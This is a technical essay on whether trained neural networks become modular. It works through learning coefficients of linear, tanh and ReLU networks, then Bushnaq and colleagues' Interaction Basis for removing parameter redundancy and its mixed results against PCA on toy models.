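Two modules can have more or less freedom than one network of the same size, depending on the width of their hidden layers. These networks also compute different kinds of functions, so a learner's task would limit which of them it could use.

Two other comparisons hold the task fixed. The first compares a modular architecture with a dense one, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The dense network can compute everything the modular one can, and more. The second compares two weight settings of the same dense network, one with all the cross-connections at zero and one with some of them nonzero. Bushnaq and colleagues' claim about training depends on the second comparison, because training changes a network's weights but not its architecture.

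### Linear networks

Aoyagi and Watanabe found the learning coefficient of every linear network with one hidden layer in 2005. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because h hidden units limit the rank of the map from inputs to outputs to h. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, tabulate the result. For N inputs, M outputs and a correct map of rank r, it has four cases:

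- If N + r > M + h, then λ = (hM − hr + Nr)/2.
- If M + r > N + h, then λ = (hN − hr + Mr)/2.
- If h + r > M + N, then λ = MN/2.
- Otherwise, λ = MN/2 − (M + N − h − r)²/8, plus 1/8 if M + N + h + r is odd.

The multiplicity m is 2 when the extra 1/8 applies and 1 in all other cases.

The smallest interesting example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. If the correct map is diagonal, two separate scalar chains can also compute it, each multiplying its own input by two weights. Each chain has λ = 1/2, so the pair has λ = 1 by the additivity theorem.

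| Rank of the correct map | Two separate chains | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ = 1, m = 3 | λ = 3/2, m = 1 |
| 1 | λ = 1, m = 2 | λ = 2, m = 2 |
| 2 | λ = 1, m = 1 | λ = 2, m = 1 |

The modular architecture has the lower coefficient at every rank, and the gap widens with the number of modules. Suppose the correct map consists of k blocks, each a d×d matrix of full rank. Then k separate networks with d units in each layer have a combined coefficient of kd²/2, while one dense network with kd units in each layer has a coefficient of k²d²/2. For ten 10×10 blocks, the coefficients are 500 and 5,000, respectively.

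Inside the dense network, however, modular solutions have no such advantage. If the correct map B in the smallest example has rank 2, any weight matrices with W₂W₁ = B must both be invertible. Changing W₂ by Δ changes the product by ΔW₁, which can be any 2×2 matrix because W₁ is invertible. The four entries of the product can therefore serve as four of the eight coordinates. The loss is quadratic in those four and does not depend on the rest, so λ is 2 at every exact solution, diagonal or not.

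The free directions also lead away from the modular solutions. Every exact solution has the form W₁ = C and W₂ = BC⁻¹ for some invertible C, which gives a four-dimensional family. If B is diagonal, W₁ and W₂ are both diagonal only when C is diagonal, up to relabelling the hidden units. These solutions form a two-dimensional subset. With k blocks of size d, the modular solutions form a kd²-dimensional subset of a k²d²-dimensional family. A Bayesian learner with a smooth prior spreads its posterior probability over the whole family, so the exactly modular solutions have probability zero in the limit of infinite data.

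When the correct map has lower rank, some exact solutions are more degenerate than others. For B = 0, the local coefficient is 3/2 if both matrices have rank 1, and 2 if W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible. Modularity still does not reduce the lowest possible coefficient. Two exact solutions with the same rank of W₁ and the same rank of W₂ differ only by invertible linear changes of the inputs, hidden units and outputs. These changes alter the loss by bounded factors, so the two solutions have the same λ. If the layers have equal widths and B is diagonal, every possible pair of ranks occurs in some diagonal solution, so every non-modular solution has the same coefficient as some modular one.

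### Deeper linear networks

Aoyagi later extended the formula to linear networks of any depth. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that the result assumes the correct function is linear, with a rank no greater than the width of the narrowest layer.

First subtract r from the width of every layer, including the inputs and outputs, to get the excess widths. If any excess width is zero, then λ = r(M + N − r)/2, whatever the depth. Otherwise, choose the ℓ + 1 smallest excess widths, M₁ to M_{ℓ+1}, so that their sum S is at least ℓ times each of them and less than ℓ times every width left out. Round S/ℓ up to a whole number q and set a = S − (q − 1)ℓ. Then

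λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ M_j²,

and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1. For the 2-2-2 network with r = 0, all three excess widths are 2, so ℓ = 2, S = 6, q = 3 and a = 2. The formula gives 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2, as before.

Depth can lower the dense network's coefficient, but only if the network has spare capacity. In a dense network with ten units in every layer, λ is 50 at any depth if the correct map has rank 10. If the correct map is zero, λ is 37.5 with two weight matrices and 27.5 with ten or more. Ten separate chains have λ = 5 in all of these cases.

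### Tanh networks with no spare units

Linear networks have many exact solutions because any invertible matrix can mix their hidden units, but tanh units allow much less mixing. Kenji Fukumizu proved in 1996 that the information matrix of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units is nonsingular exactly when no hidden unit is redundant. For squared error, this matrix is proportional to the Hessian at an exact solution.

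Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, restate the theorem and spell out the condition. A network is irreducible if

1. every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight, apart from its bias;
2. every hidden unit has at least one nonzero outgoing weight;
3. no two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, up to a change of sign.

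The theorem holds for any positive continuous density of inputs, according to *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025).

To first order, changing one parameter changes the output by a multiple of the constant 1, a unit's output tanh(w·x + b), its slope tanh′(w·x + b), or that slope times one of the inputs. Bioli and colleagues prove that for an irreducible network these functions are linearly independent on any open region of inputs, so every combination of small parameter changes alters the output to first order. The loss is therefore quadratic in every parameter, and λ is half the number of parameters.

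The three conditions allow individual weights to be zero, so an irreducible network can be modular. If each module is irreducible, the dense network that contains them, with all cross-connections set to zero, is also irreducible. Two units in different modules cannot have matching incoming weights, because they receive different inputs.

A dense network with two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, with biases on the hidden and output units, has 8 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 22 parameters, so λ = 11 at every irreducible setting. If the task consists of two separate one-input functions, each of which needs two hidden units, two separate networks can compute it. Each has 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 parameters and a coefficient of 3.5, so together they have λ = 7.

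The dense network still has a coefficient of 11, not 7, when it is set to the same two modules. Its eight cross-weights have to stay at zero, and a weight that must be zero adds as much to λ as one that must be 0.7, so together they add 4. A prior that favours small weights doesn't change this if its density is positive and finite.

Bioli and colleagues show that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering hidden units and flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights and its bias. An irreducible network with four hidden units therefore has 4! · 2⁴ = 384 equivalent parameter settings. Either all of them are modular or none are, so the task determines whether the network is modular. A task that required all 22 weights to be nonzero would also have λ = 11.

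This also answers the forum question for irreducible tanh networks. Two modules, each with one input, five hidden units and one output, have 32 parameters in total. A dense network with two inputs, six hidden units and two outputs also has 32. Both have λ = 16, so dividing the parameters between two modules does not change the coefficient.

ReLU networks with one hidden layer behave similarly. Aoyagi shows that their coefficient is a sum over groups of hidden units. Each group contributes like a linear network with one extra input for the bias. If the dense network's four hidden units all switch on at different boundaries, each forms its own group. Without output biases, a unit with two inputs and two outputs contributes (3 + 2 − 1)/2 = 2, so the dense network has λ = 8 with or without its cross-connections. Two separate ReLU networks, with two hidden units each, together have λ = 4.

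### What a modular architecture gains

A lower coefficient helps a learner that starts with the right architecture. In the tanh example, a Bayesian learner's expected prediction error, λ/n, is 7/n for the separate networks and 11/n for the dense one, so the dense network needs 57 percent more examples to reach the same error. With ten such modules, the coefficients are 35 and 215, and the dense network needs about six times as many examples. A Bayesian learner that compared the two architectures directly would eventually assign the modular one a higher probability, because both fit equally well and the modular one has the lower coefficient.

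Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, claim a much larger saving. According to them, the number of examples that an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the dimension m of the task's input, while a modular network's requirement need not grow with m at all. Their theory makes strong assumptions:

- The network's output is linear in its parameters, which multiply random Gaussian features.
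- The learner fits the training data with the smallest possible weights.
- The task is a sum of functions, each of which depends on only b linear combinations of the inputs, where b is small.
- The modular network has the same form, and adds its modules' outputs together.

They also assume that an undivided network with p parameters cannot fit a share (p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m) of the target's variance, where Ω is a constant. If Ω = 2 and p = 1,000, that share is 3 percent for a one-dimensional input (m = 1) and 81 percent for a five-dimensional one (m = 5). In a modular network, b replaces m in the exponent. With b = 1 and the same Ω and p, the share stays at 3 percent however many inputs the whole task has.

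The modular model needs fewer examples even though its learning coefficient is higher. In the undivided model, each of the p parameters has an independent effect, so λ = p/2. In the modular model, all the modules use the same features, so only the sums of their parameters affect the output. There are mb + p such sums, including those for the modules' input directions, so λ = (mb + p)/2. The modular model's advantage comes from the assumption about high-dimensional functions, under which its parameters can represent more of the target.

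The experiments also show that a modular architecture is not enough to find a task's modules. On a regression task built from sums of sine waves, undivided networks did better than modular ones when both started from random weights. Boopathy and colleagues then chose the modules' starting input directions with a separate procedure that looks for directions in which small weights can fit the training data. Modular networks that started this way needed fewer examples than undivided networks or modular networks with random starting weights.

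On a nonlinear version of the task with five modules, the average test loss over five runs was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the randomly initialised modular network and 0.39 with the new procedure. The procedure also improved accuracy when the network had to classify several CIFAR-10 images at once. In practice, the number of examples needed still grew with the input dimension, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks. These experiments compare architectures or starting points, so they do not test whether training makes a dense network modular.

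### Networks with spare capacity

Within one dense tanh network, exact solutions can differ in λ only if the network has more hidden units than it needs. In that case, a unit that the correct function requires raises λ more than a spare one does. By Kurumadani's bound for tanh networks without biases, each required unit adds at most (M + N)/2 to λ, which is 2 for a network with two inputs and two outputs. When all the spare units' weights are zero, the first two spare units add at most 1 each, and the next few add at most 1/3 each.

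This may favor simple functions when several functions fit the data. In a network with six hidden units, a function that requires all six has λ = 12, and one that requires only four has λ of at most 10. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* makes a related point about networks whose activation function is the square. In the generic case, each distinct hidden unit adds (d + p − 1)/2 to λ, up to a ceiling, where d is the number of inputs and p the number of outputs. For solutions that use fewer distinct units, the paper suggests applying the same formula to those units alone. This omits the spare units, which also add to λ.

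A preference for low λ favours functions that require fewer units, and it favours modular and non-modular functions equally if they require the same number. To infer a preference for modularity from this, one would have to show that modular functions tend to require fewer units on the tasks that networks learn.

Spare capacity can also favour a modular arrangement of a single function. Suppose a network without biases has two inputs, three tanh units and two outputs, and the correct outputs are tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂). Two units are enough, so the third can be a copy of the first, with both computing tanh(x₁). The copy feeds the first output with weight c, between 0 and 1, and the second with weight s. The original feeds the same outputs with weights 1 − c and −s. The fit is exact for any c and s. If s = 0, the two modules are separate. Otherwise, the original and the copy send cancelling signals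 to the second output.

Now let the incoming weights of the two copies differ by a small vector η, while their average, weighted by 1 − c and c, stays fixed. The first-order changes in the first output cancel, which leaves an error of order |η|². The error in the second output is of order s|η|, because there the two copies have opposite signs. Near such a solution, the loss is within constant factors of eight ordinary squared parameters plus

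s²|η|² + |η|⁴.

The eight squares contribute 4 to λ. If s is not zero at the solution, the remaining terms behave like |η|² and contribute another 1, so λ = 5. If s is zero at the solution, the volume of nearby parameters with loss below ε is larger. For each nearby value of s, the vectors η with loss below ε fill a disc whose area is roughly the smaller of √ε and ε/s². Integrating this area over s gives a multiple of ε^(3/4), so the remaining terms contribute 3/4 and λ = 4.75. The modular arrangement therefore has the lower coefficient, even though both arrangements compute the same function with the same network.

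For a Bayesian learner, the posterior density at s = 1 is lower than at s = 0 by a factor of about √n, up to constant factors, or about 100 after 10,000 examples. Linear units would not produce this difference, because their two copies could differ without causing any second-order error in the first output.

The advantage comes from the agreement between the copies. If the correct function required the first unit to send its value equally to both outputs, both copies would do the same in the most degenerate arrangement, which would not be modular. The example also depends on the number of inputs, because with two outputs and more than three inputs, λ is lowest when the spare unit has no outgoing weights. Such a unit can receive input from both modules but passes nothing between them.

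## Removing redundancy to find a simpler description of a network

Even if a trained network contains modules, redundant parameters can hide them. Take a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = ½h₁ − ½h₂.

All eight weights are nonzero, and each hidden unit depends on both inputs. But y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = x₂, so the network only does two separate multiplications. The same architecture could compute this function with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and then four of the weights would be zero.

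Bushnaq and colleagues propose to describe networks so that any two parameter settings that compute the same function get the same description. The differences between such settings carry no information about the function, so ignoring them should make its structure easier to see. They conjecture that a description with no redundancy left would need only as many parameters as the effective parameter count. Such a description might still be hard to interpret. Graziani's coordinates, for example, remove all redundancy near almost every setting of certain networks, but they do not correspond to identifiable parts.

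To remove redundancy, one first has to find it. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources and do not claim that the list is complete.

### Dependent activations

Suppose a layer has activations f and the next layer's neurons receive the preactivations p = Wf. We can treat each bias as a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1. By the chain rule, the derivative of output y_k with respect to a weight is

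∂y_k/∂W_ij = (∂y_k/∂p_i) · f_j.

The first factor is an entry of the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the preactivations on input x. If W changes by a small matrix Δ, the outputs change by about J(x)Δf(x), so

L_B ≈ average over x of ‖J(x) Δ f(x)‖².

The loss is flat to second order along Δ if J(x)Δf(x) is zero on every training input. This holds, for example, if Δf(x) is always zero, which requires the activations to be linearly dependent.

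For example, suppose the second of two activations is always twice the first. When the activations are (3, 6), a neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) has a preactivation of 9, and so does a neuron with weights (5, −1). In general, adding any multiple of (2, −1) to a neuron's weights, however large, leaves its preactivation exactly the same. If the next layer has three neurons, each has this freedom, so there are three free directions in the space of the six weights. Each linear dependence thus frees as many parameters as there are neurons in the next layer.

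Activations in real networks are rarely exactly dependent. If they vary along some direction with root-mean-square size σ, moving a neuron's weights a distance t along that direction changes its preactivation by about tσ and the loss in proportion to t²σ². Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ignore directions with σ below √ε, where ε is the loss cutoff.

A dependence that holds on the training data may fail on other inputs. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduces the effect of such failures. In the example, it would move the weights from (1, 1) towards (0.6, 1.2), the smallest pair that still gives 9. If a new input produced the activations (5, 5), the original weights would give 10, but the smaller ones would still give 9, because the direction (2, −1), which never occurred in training, adds nothing to their output.

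### Dependent Jacobians

J(x)Δf(x) is also zero if changing some combination of preactivations never affects the outputs. Each such combination gives one flat direction per activation in the current layer, since each activation's column of weights can be changed separately.

Suppose three activations feed two preactivations and the output is p₁ + p₂. Only the sum of the two rows of weights matters, so three of the six weights are free. Now let the output be

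p₁ + p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)²

and suppose that the two rows are equal in the trained network. Then p₁ = p₂ on every input, the derivatives are the same as before, and three directions are still flat to second order. But if the rows move apart by δ, the output changes by (δ·f)² and the loss grows as the fourth power of δ. If the activations are independent and symmetric about zero, λ is 3/2 + 3/4, which gives an effective parameter count of 4.5 instead of 3. Bushnaq and colleagues note that higher-order terms can have this effect, so dependent Jacobians do not always give exactly free parameters.

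They also state that a dependence in the Jacobians between two later layers always produces one here. This is true of linear layers, but not of ReLU layers. Suppose the output is ReLU(p₁) − ReLU(p₂), so that raising both neurons' activations equally has no effect. If only the first neuron fires on one input and only the second on another, the derivatives with respect to p₁ and p₂ are (1, 0) and (0, −1). Changing the preactivations in any fixed direction then changes the output on at least one of the inputs. The dependence remains if the two neurons always fire together.

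### Synchronised neurons

ReLU neurons are synchronised if they fire on exactly the same training inputs. A block of synchronised neurons acts like a linear layer with a single on-off switch. As in a linear network, multiplying the block's incoming weights by an invertible matrix C and its outgoing weights by C⁻¹ leaves the network's output on the training inputs unchanged, provided that the neurons still fire on the same inputs. This condition holds if C has no negative entries.

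Suppose two neurons have preactivations (2, 1) and outgoing weights (3, 5), and so contribute 11. We can add the second neuron's incoming weights to the first's and subtract the first's outgoing weight from the second's. The preactivations become (3, 1), the outgoing weights become (3, 2), and the contribution is still 11. On an input with preactivations (2, −1), where the neurons are not synchronised, the same change would reduce the contribution from 6 to 3. If this reduction occurred on one input in 10,000, the behavioural loss would be 0.0009, which is negligible at a cutoff of 0.001 but not at 0.0001.

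A block of s neurons has s² free parameters, one for each entry in C. Six neurons that all fire on different inputs have 6 free parameters, one for rescaling each neuron. Three synchronised pairs have 12, and a single block of six has 36. Attention heads can be synchronised too. If two heads of width 64 always attend to the same positions, they gain 2 · 64² = 8,192 free parameters beyond those they have separately.

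This count assumes that the weights into and out of the block have full rank. Otherwise, some of the freedom may already have been counted under dependent activations or Jacobians. Consider a block of h neurons with N inputs and M outputs, whose weight matrices have ranks r_in and r_out. If the inputs vary in every direction while the block is on, the number of directions that are flat to second order is

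M(h − r_in) + N(h − r_out) + r_in r_out.

The first term comes from dependent activations, the second from dependent Jacobians, and the third from synchronisation. Bushnaq and colleagues use r_in² for the third term, which is correct only if the ranks are equal. Two neurons with proportional incoming weights but unrelated outgoing weights have r_in = 1 and r_out = 2. Synchronisation adds 2 free parameters here, because each neuron can still be rescaled, but r_in² gives 1.

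Even a correct count of flat directions can overstate the freedom if moving along one direction stops another from being flat. In the network w₂w₁x with both weights at zero, the formula counts both weights as free and gives an effective parameter count of 0, but the correct count is 1.

### Turning free parameters into missing connections

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that removing redundancy should leave fewer interactions between neighbouring layers. They show how to trade free parameters for connections of weight zero, working from the input layer to the output layer.

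The first redundancy to remove comes from dependent activations. If the second activation is always twice the first, a neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 1) can use (3, 0) instead. Each neuron in that layer loses one connection this way, so the number of missing connections equals the number of freed parameters.

For synchronised neurons, they change the coordinates of the block's activations. Suppose two synchronised neurons read three inputs with the weights

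W = [ 2 1 4 ; 1 1 3 ].

The inverse of the first two columns is C = [ 1 −1 ; −1 2 ], and

CW = [ 1 0 1 ; 0 1 2 ].

The first new variable has no connection from the second input, and the second new variable has none from the first input. In general, a block of s neurons gains s² − s zeros, one for each free parameter beyond the s rescalings.

This step requires the chosen square submatrix of weights to be invertible. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a pseudoinverse when it is not, but that would discard part of the block's output. If the incoming weight matrix has full rank, one can choose other columns instead.

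They also state that C can be moved inside the ReLU, so that C·ReLU(p) = ReLU(Cp). This generally fails when C has negative entries. For example, inputs (−1, 4, 0) give preactivations (2, 3), so both neurons fire and the new variables should be (−1, 4), but a ReLU would change the −1 to 0. The transformation works only if the new variables keep the original block's on-off switch, which still depends on all the inputs. With inputs (1, 0, 0), both neurons fire and the first new variable is 1. If the second input drops to −3, both neurons switch off and that variable becomes 0, even though CW has no connection between it and the second input. The connections missing from CW are therefore absent only while the switch stays in one position.

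The argument covers exact dependence among activations and exact synchronisation, but not dependent Jacobians. It also does not show that the remaining connections are sparse. In the network at the start of this section, the hidden units form one linear block. Taking C as the inverse of the first weight matrix gives h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, which removes two connections. The other two zeros, between the hidden units and the outputs, occur because each output depends on only one input. If the outputs had been 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂, the same procedure would have left the second layer fully connected.

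### Constructing the Interaction Basis

The procedure above is awkward to use when activations are only approximately dependent, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose another for practical use. The Interaction Basis is a new set of coordinates for each layer's activations, computed from two matrices:

G = average over x of f fᵀ, and M = average over x of (∂y/∂f)ᵀ(∂y/∂f).

G describes how the activations vary, and M describes how strongly the outputs respond to them. The aim is to find coordinates in which both matrices are diagonal, and then to drop any coordinates that never vary or never affect the outputs.

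As an example, take a layer with three activations: a, b and a second copy of a. Let a and b be uncorrelated with mean square 1, and let the output be the sum of the first and third activations, which is 2a. Then

G = [ 1 0 1 ; 0 1 0 ; 1 0 1 ] and M = [ 1 0 1 ; 0 0 0 ; 1 0 1 ].

1. Whiten the activations. Rotate to the eigenvectors of G, drop those with eigenvalue zero, and divide each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. Here the difference between the two copies of a disappears. The remaining coordinates are a and b, and G is now the identity matrix.
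2. Recompute M in these coordinates and rotate to its eigenvectors. Since G is the identity, a rotation does not change it. In the example M is already diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.
3. Drop coordinates where M has eigenvalue zero, and multiply the others by the square root of their eigenvalues. This removes b, which varies but has no effect, and leaves the single coordinate 2a.

The main text of the 2024 proposal gives inconsistent exponents for the two rescalings. The companion paper by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), *The Local Interaction Basis*, has the correct formula. Leaving out its centring step, this is

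f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V (D^(1/2))⁺ U f,

where G = UᵀDU, the whitened version of M is VᵀΛV, and the plus sign means that nonzero entries are inverted and zeros stay zero.

In the final coordinates, M is the identity and G is Λ. The outputs are equally sensitive to every coordinate, on average, so a coordinate's mean square measures how much its variation affects the outputs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only G, ranks directions by how much the activations vary. Suppose two uncorrelated activations each feed a separate output. The first has a root-mean-square size of 10 and a weight of 0.1, and the second has a size of 1 and a weight of 3. PCA ranks the first higher. The Interaction Basis gives them importances of (10 · 0.1)² = 1 and (1 · 3)² = 9, so it ranks the second higher.

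The companion paper mostly uses a local version that takes less compute. This version works backwards from the last layer and computes M from the gradients of the next layer's new coordinates rather than those of the final outputs. It also subtracts the mean from each activation first.

### Invariance and linear networks

The Interaction Basis does not depend on which linear mixture of activations a layer uses. If we replace the activations f by Rf for an invertible matrix R, and the weights W applied to them by WR⁻¹, the network computes the same function. Whitening either f or Rf makes G the identity, so the two sets of whitened coordinates can differ only by a rotation or reflection Q. The whitened matrix M then becomes QMQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as M and has eigenvectors multiplied by Q. The final coordinates are therefore the same up to sign.

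If M has a repeated eigenvalue, its eigenvectors are not unique, and any rotation among the corresponding coordinates is equally valid. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that in practice the eigenvectors will mostly be ambiguous only in sign. But repeated eigenvalues can easily occur in a modular network, because two modules may have equally important outputs. If a network outputs x₁ and x₂ separately, and these are uncorrelated with equal mean squares, the basis could equally be their sum and difference. With finite data the eigenvalues would differ slightly, and sampling noise would determine the rotation.

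For a linear network, the outputs are a matrix A times the whitened activations g. Write the singular value decomposition of A as PΣQᵀ, where P and Q have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal. Then M = AᵀA = QΣ²Qᵀ, and the new coordinates are

f̂ = ΣQᵀg = PᵀAg = Pᵀy.

These are the principal components of the outputs, computed without subtracting the mean. Every layer has the same coordinates, so the connections between successive layers form an identity matrix. In the network from the start of this section, if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean square 1, the hidden coordinates are 2x₁ and x₂. The eight nonzero weights reduce to two separate paths.

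This works because the two outputs are uncorrelated and differ in size. If the outputs were instead x₁ and x₂, each with mean square 1 and with correlation 0.5, the coordinates would be (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with mean squares 1.5 and 0.5. Each coordinate would then combine both modules. The Interaction Basis can therefore mix modules that are separate under the additivity theorem, which does not require uncorrelated outputs when the loss is squared error.

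### Two assumptions about the Hessian

Bushnaq and colleagues derive the basis from the Hessian of the behavioural loss. Up to a constant, its entry for two weights W_ij and W_i′j′, which may be in different layers, is the average over x of

f_j f_j′ · Σ_k (∂y_k/∂p_i)(∂y_k/∂p_i′).

They make two simplifying assumptions:

1. The average of this product equals the average of f_j f_j′ times the average of the sum over k.
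2. Entries that link weights in different layers are zero.

The Hessian then splits into one block per layer. Each eigenvalue of a block is an eigenvalue of G times an eigenvalue of K, the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x), so the only flat directions left are those due to dependent activations or Jacobians. M is WᵀKW, so it also excludes combinations of activations that the weights W map to zero.

Neither assumption can create a flat direction that the true Hessian lacks, but both can miss some. For the first, take the ReLU network

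y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first neuron fires only on the first input, where x₂ = 0, so small changes to its weight from x₂ have no effect. The second neuron's weight from x₁ is free for the same reason. The true Hessian has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. But G and K are both half the identity matrix, so the approximation gives four eigenvalues of ¼ and no flat directions.

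Both assumptions come from an optimisation method that Martens and Grosse describe in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). Their method uses the Fisher information matrix, which corresponds to the Hessian of the behavioural loss for networks that output probabilities. They call the first assumption "a major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic conditions. The approximation still reproduced the coarse structure of the matrix in a small tanh network that they had partially trained on images of digits.

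Their evidence for the second assumption is weaker. In the same network, the inverse of the matrix was small away from the diagonal, but the matrix itself was not, and the inverse still linked adjacent layers. A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, so this does not suggest that each eigenvector belongs to a single layer.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the error from each assumption in small tanh networks, also trained on digits. They tested how well the inverse of the approximate Hessian undid the true one. At depth 1, the first assumption accounted for 93 percent of the total error and the second for 7 percent. At depth 8, the shares were 85 and 13 percent. The eigenvectors of the approximate blocks also matched the true ones less well in deeper networks. This matters because the Interaction Basis relies on directions as well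 as sizes. However, the test did not measure how many flat directions the approximation missed.

### At most one feature per dimension

A change of basis cannot produce more coordinates than the layer has neurons. Some researchers think that networks store more features than that by giving them overlapping directions and activating only a few at a time, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is active on each input. G is then half the identity matrix, so it can't be used to tell that there are three features.

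Apollo Research, the organisation behind both papers, said it left out superposition because it wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and make a bet independent of other work in the field. The 2024 proposal already suggested that dropping the two Hessian assumptions might require more coordinates than dimensions.

### Redundancy that remains

The Interaction Basis does not remove all the redundancy of synchronised neurons. Mixing the neurons in a block changes their activations linearly, so the coordinates do not depend on the mixture. But describing how one layer's coordinates produce the next layer's still requires the original weights and ReLUs, and that description still contains the s² free parameters of each block.

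The basis also keeps or drops coordinates according to first derivatives, so it misses higher-order effects. In the example with the output p₁ + p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)², it would drop p₁ − p₂. That leaves three weights, fewer than the effective parameter count of 4.5.

First derivatives can also mislead in another way. Suppose an activation f is always 1 or −1, and the output is tanh(20f). The derivative at both values is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so M is practically zero and the basis would drop the activation, even though it determines whether the output is 1 or −1. A commenter on Apollo Research's summary raised a similar concern about saturated softmax functions, whose outputs barely change when their inputs change slightly. According to a reply, evaluating the gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results.

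Finally, free directions that involve several layers can change the basis. Suppose the first layer computes w·tanh(x) and also passes x on unchanged, and the second layer adds u·tanh(x). The output is (w + u)tanh(x), so raising w and lowering u by the same amount does not affect it.

| Weights | Activations between the layers | Interaction Basis |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, u = 0 | x and tanh(x) | one coordinate, proportional to tanh(x) |
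| w = 0, u = 1 | x and 0 | one coordinate, proportional to x |
| w = u = ½ | x and ½ tanh(x) | two coordinates |

All three settings compute the same function and have the same learning coefficient, but their bases differ in content and size. The second layer recomputes part of what the first layer did, so the difference is not just a linear change of one layer. Transformers typically have connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged, which make this kind of redundancy possible.

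Because G and M are averages over the whole dataset, the basis also misses redundancy that occurs only on some inputs. In the two-neuron ReLU network above, the second neuron's weights do not matter on the input (1, 0), and the first neuron's do not matter on (0, 1). *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a later method for finding this kind of redundancy. It searches for directions in parameter space that one can remove on some inputs without changing the output.

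## How the methods for finding interpretable parts performed

If redundancy hides a network's structure, removing it should give coordinates that are easier to interpret and that each interact with only a few coordinates in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in 2024 by applying the Local Interaction Basis (LIB) to two toy networks and two language models. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't account for how activations affect later layers. The LIB had some advantages on the toy networks but gave no substantial improvement on the language models.

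### Measuring and removing connections

The experiments measured the strength of a connection with integrated gradients. Let f_j be a coordinate in one layer and F_i a coordinate in the next. On input x, the part of F_i that this method attributes to f_j is

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂f_j)(αf(x)) dα.

The integral averages the derivative along a straight path from zero activations to the actual ones. For each i, the attributions add up to the total change in F_i along that path. The connection strength E_ij is the root mean square of A_ij over the data, so positive and negative effects do not cancel.

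Averaging along a path helps when a function is saturated. In the previous section's example, tanh(20f), the integrated gradient at f = 1 is practically 1. But the LIB still uses ordinary derivatives, so it would drop this coordinate before anyone could measure its connections.

To remove the connection from f_j to F_i, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the layer twice, once with f_j set to zero and once normally. They kept F_i from the first run and all other coordinates from the second, and passed the combination through the rest of the network. They removed connections starting with the weakest, and counted how many had to remain for the network to keep its performance. The count depends on the ranking, because if an important connection is ranked too low, removal stops there and every connection ranked above it remains, including any the network doesn't need.

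They then searched for modules by giving each connection the logarithmic weight a_ij = log(E_ij/ε), where ε is the smallest strength needed to keep performance high. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a graph into communities, looks for the division that maximises

Q = (1/2M) Σ (a_ij − k_i k_j/2M),

where the sum runs over connected layers and counts only pairs of nodes in the same module. Here k_i is the total weight at node i and M is the total weight of the graph. The subtracted term estimates how much weight would fall within modules by chance, so a single module containing the whole network no longer wins automatically. Bushnaq and colleagues would have preferred to count how many nodes one must remove to disconnect two modules, but that was too expensive to compute.

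### Results on toy networks

The first toy network was a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer (an ordinary layer of neurons). It added two numbers between 0 and 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. Transformers tend to solve this task with sine waves of a few frequencies, so a coordinate with a clear meaning should mostly follow a single frequency. All five versions of the network, trained from different random starts, reached 100 percent accuracy.

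The LIB was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues searched the first 25 coordinates between the attention and MLP layers of each of the five networks for those with incoming connections but no outgoing ones. They found 14 in total with PCA and 3 with the LIB.

The LIB coordinates were not clearly easier to interpret than the PCA coordinates. Among the ten most important coordinates in each layer, a single frequency explained over 90 percent of the variance in 74 LIB coordinates and 68 PCA coordinates. LIB's lead came entirely from one network, and the totals in the other four were 61 for LIB and 63 for PCA.

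The results for connections were also mixed. To keep 99.9 percent accuracy, the LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three. On one network, the global version of the basis, which uses derivatives of the final outputs, needed 131 connections across the attention layer, compared with 133 for the LIB, and both needed 82 across the MLP layer.

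The module search mostly separated the main frequencies in one of the five networks. Bushnaq and colleagues picked this network as the simplest and adjusted the algorithm's resolution for it. The modules were less clear in the other networks, and the team concluded that the search was unreliable.

The second toy network classified CIFAR-10 images using two hidden layers of 60 neurons. Its accuracy was about 47 percent, compared with 41 percent for logistic regression on the raw pixels. The LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five trained copies, and 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough for good performance.

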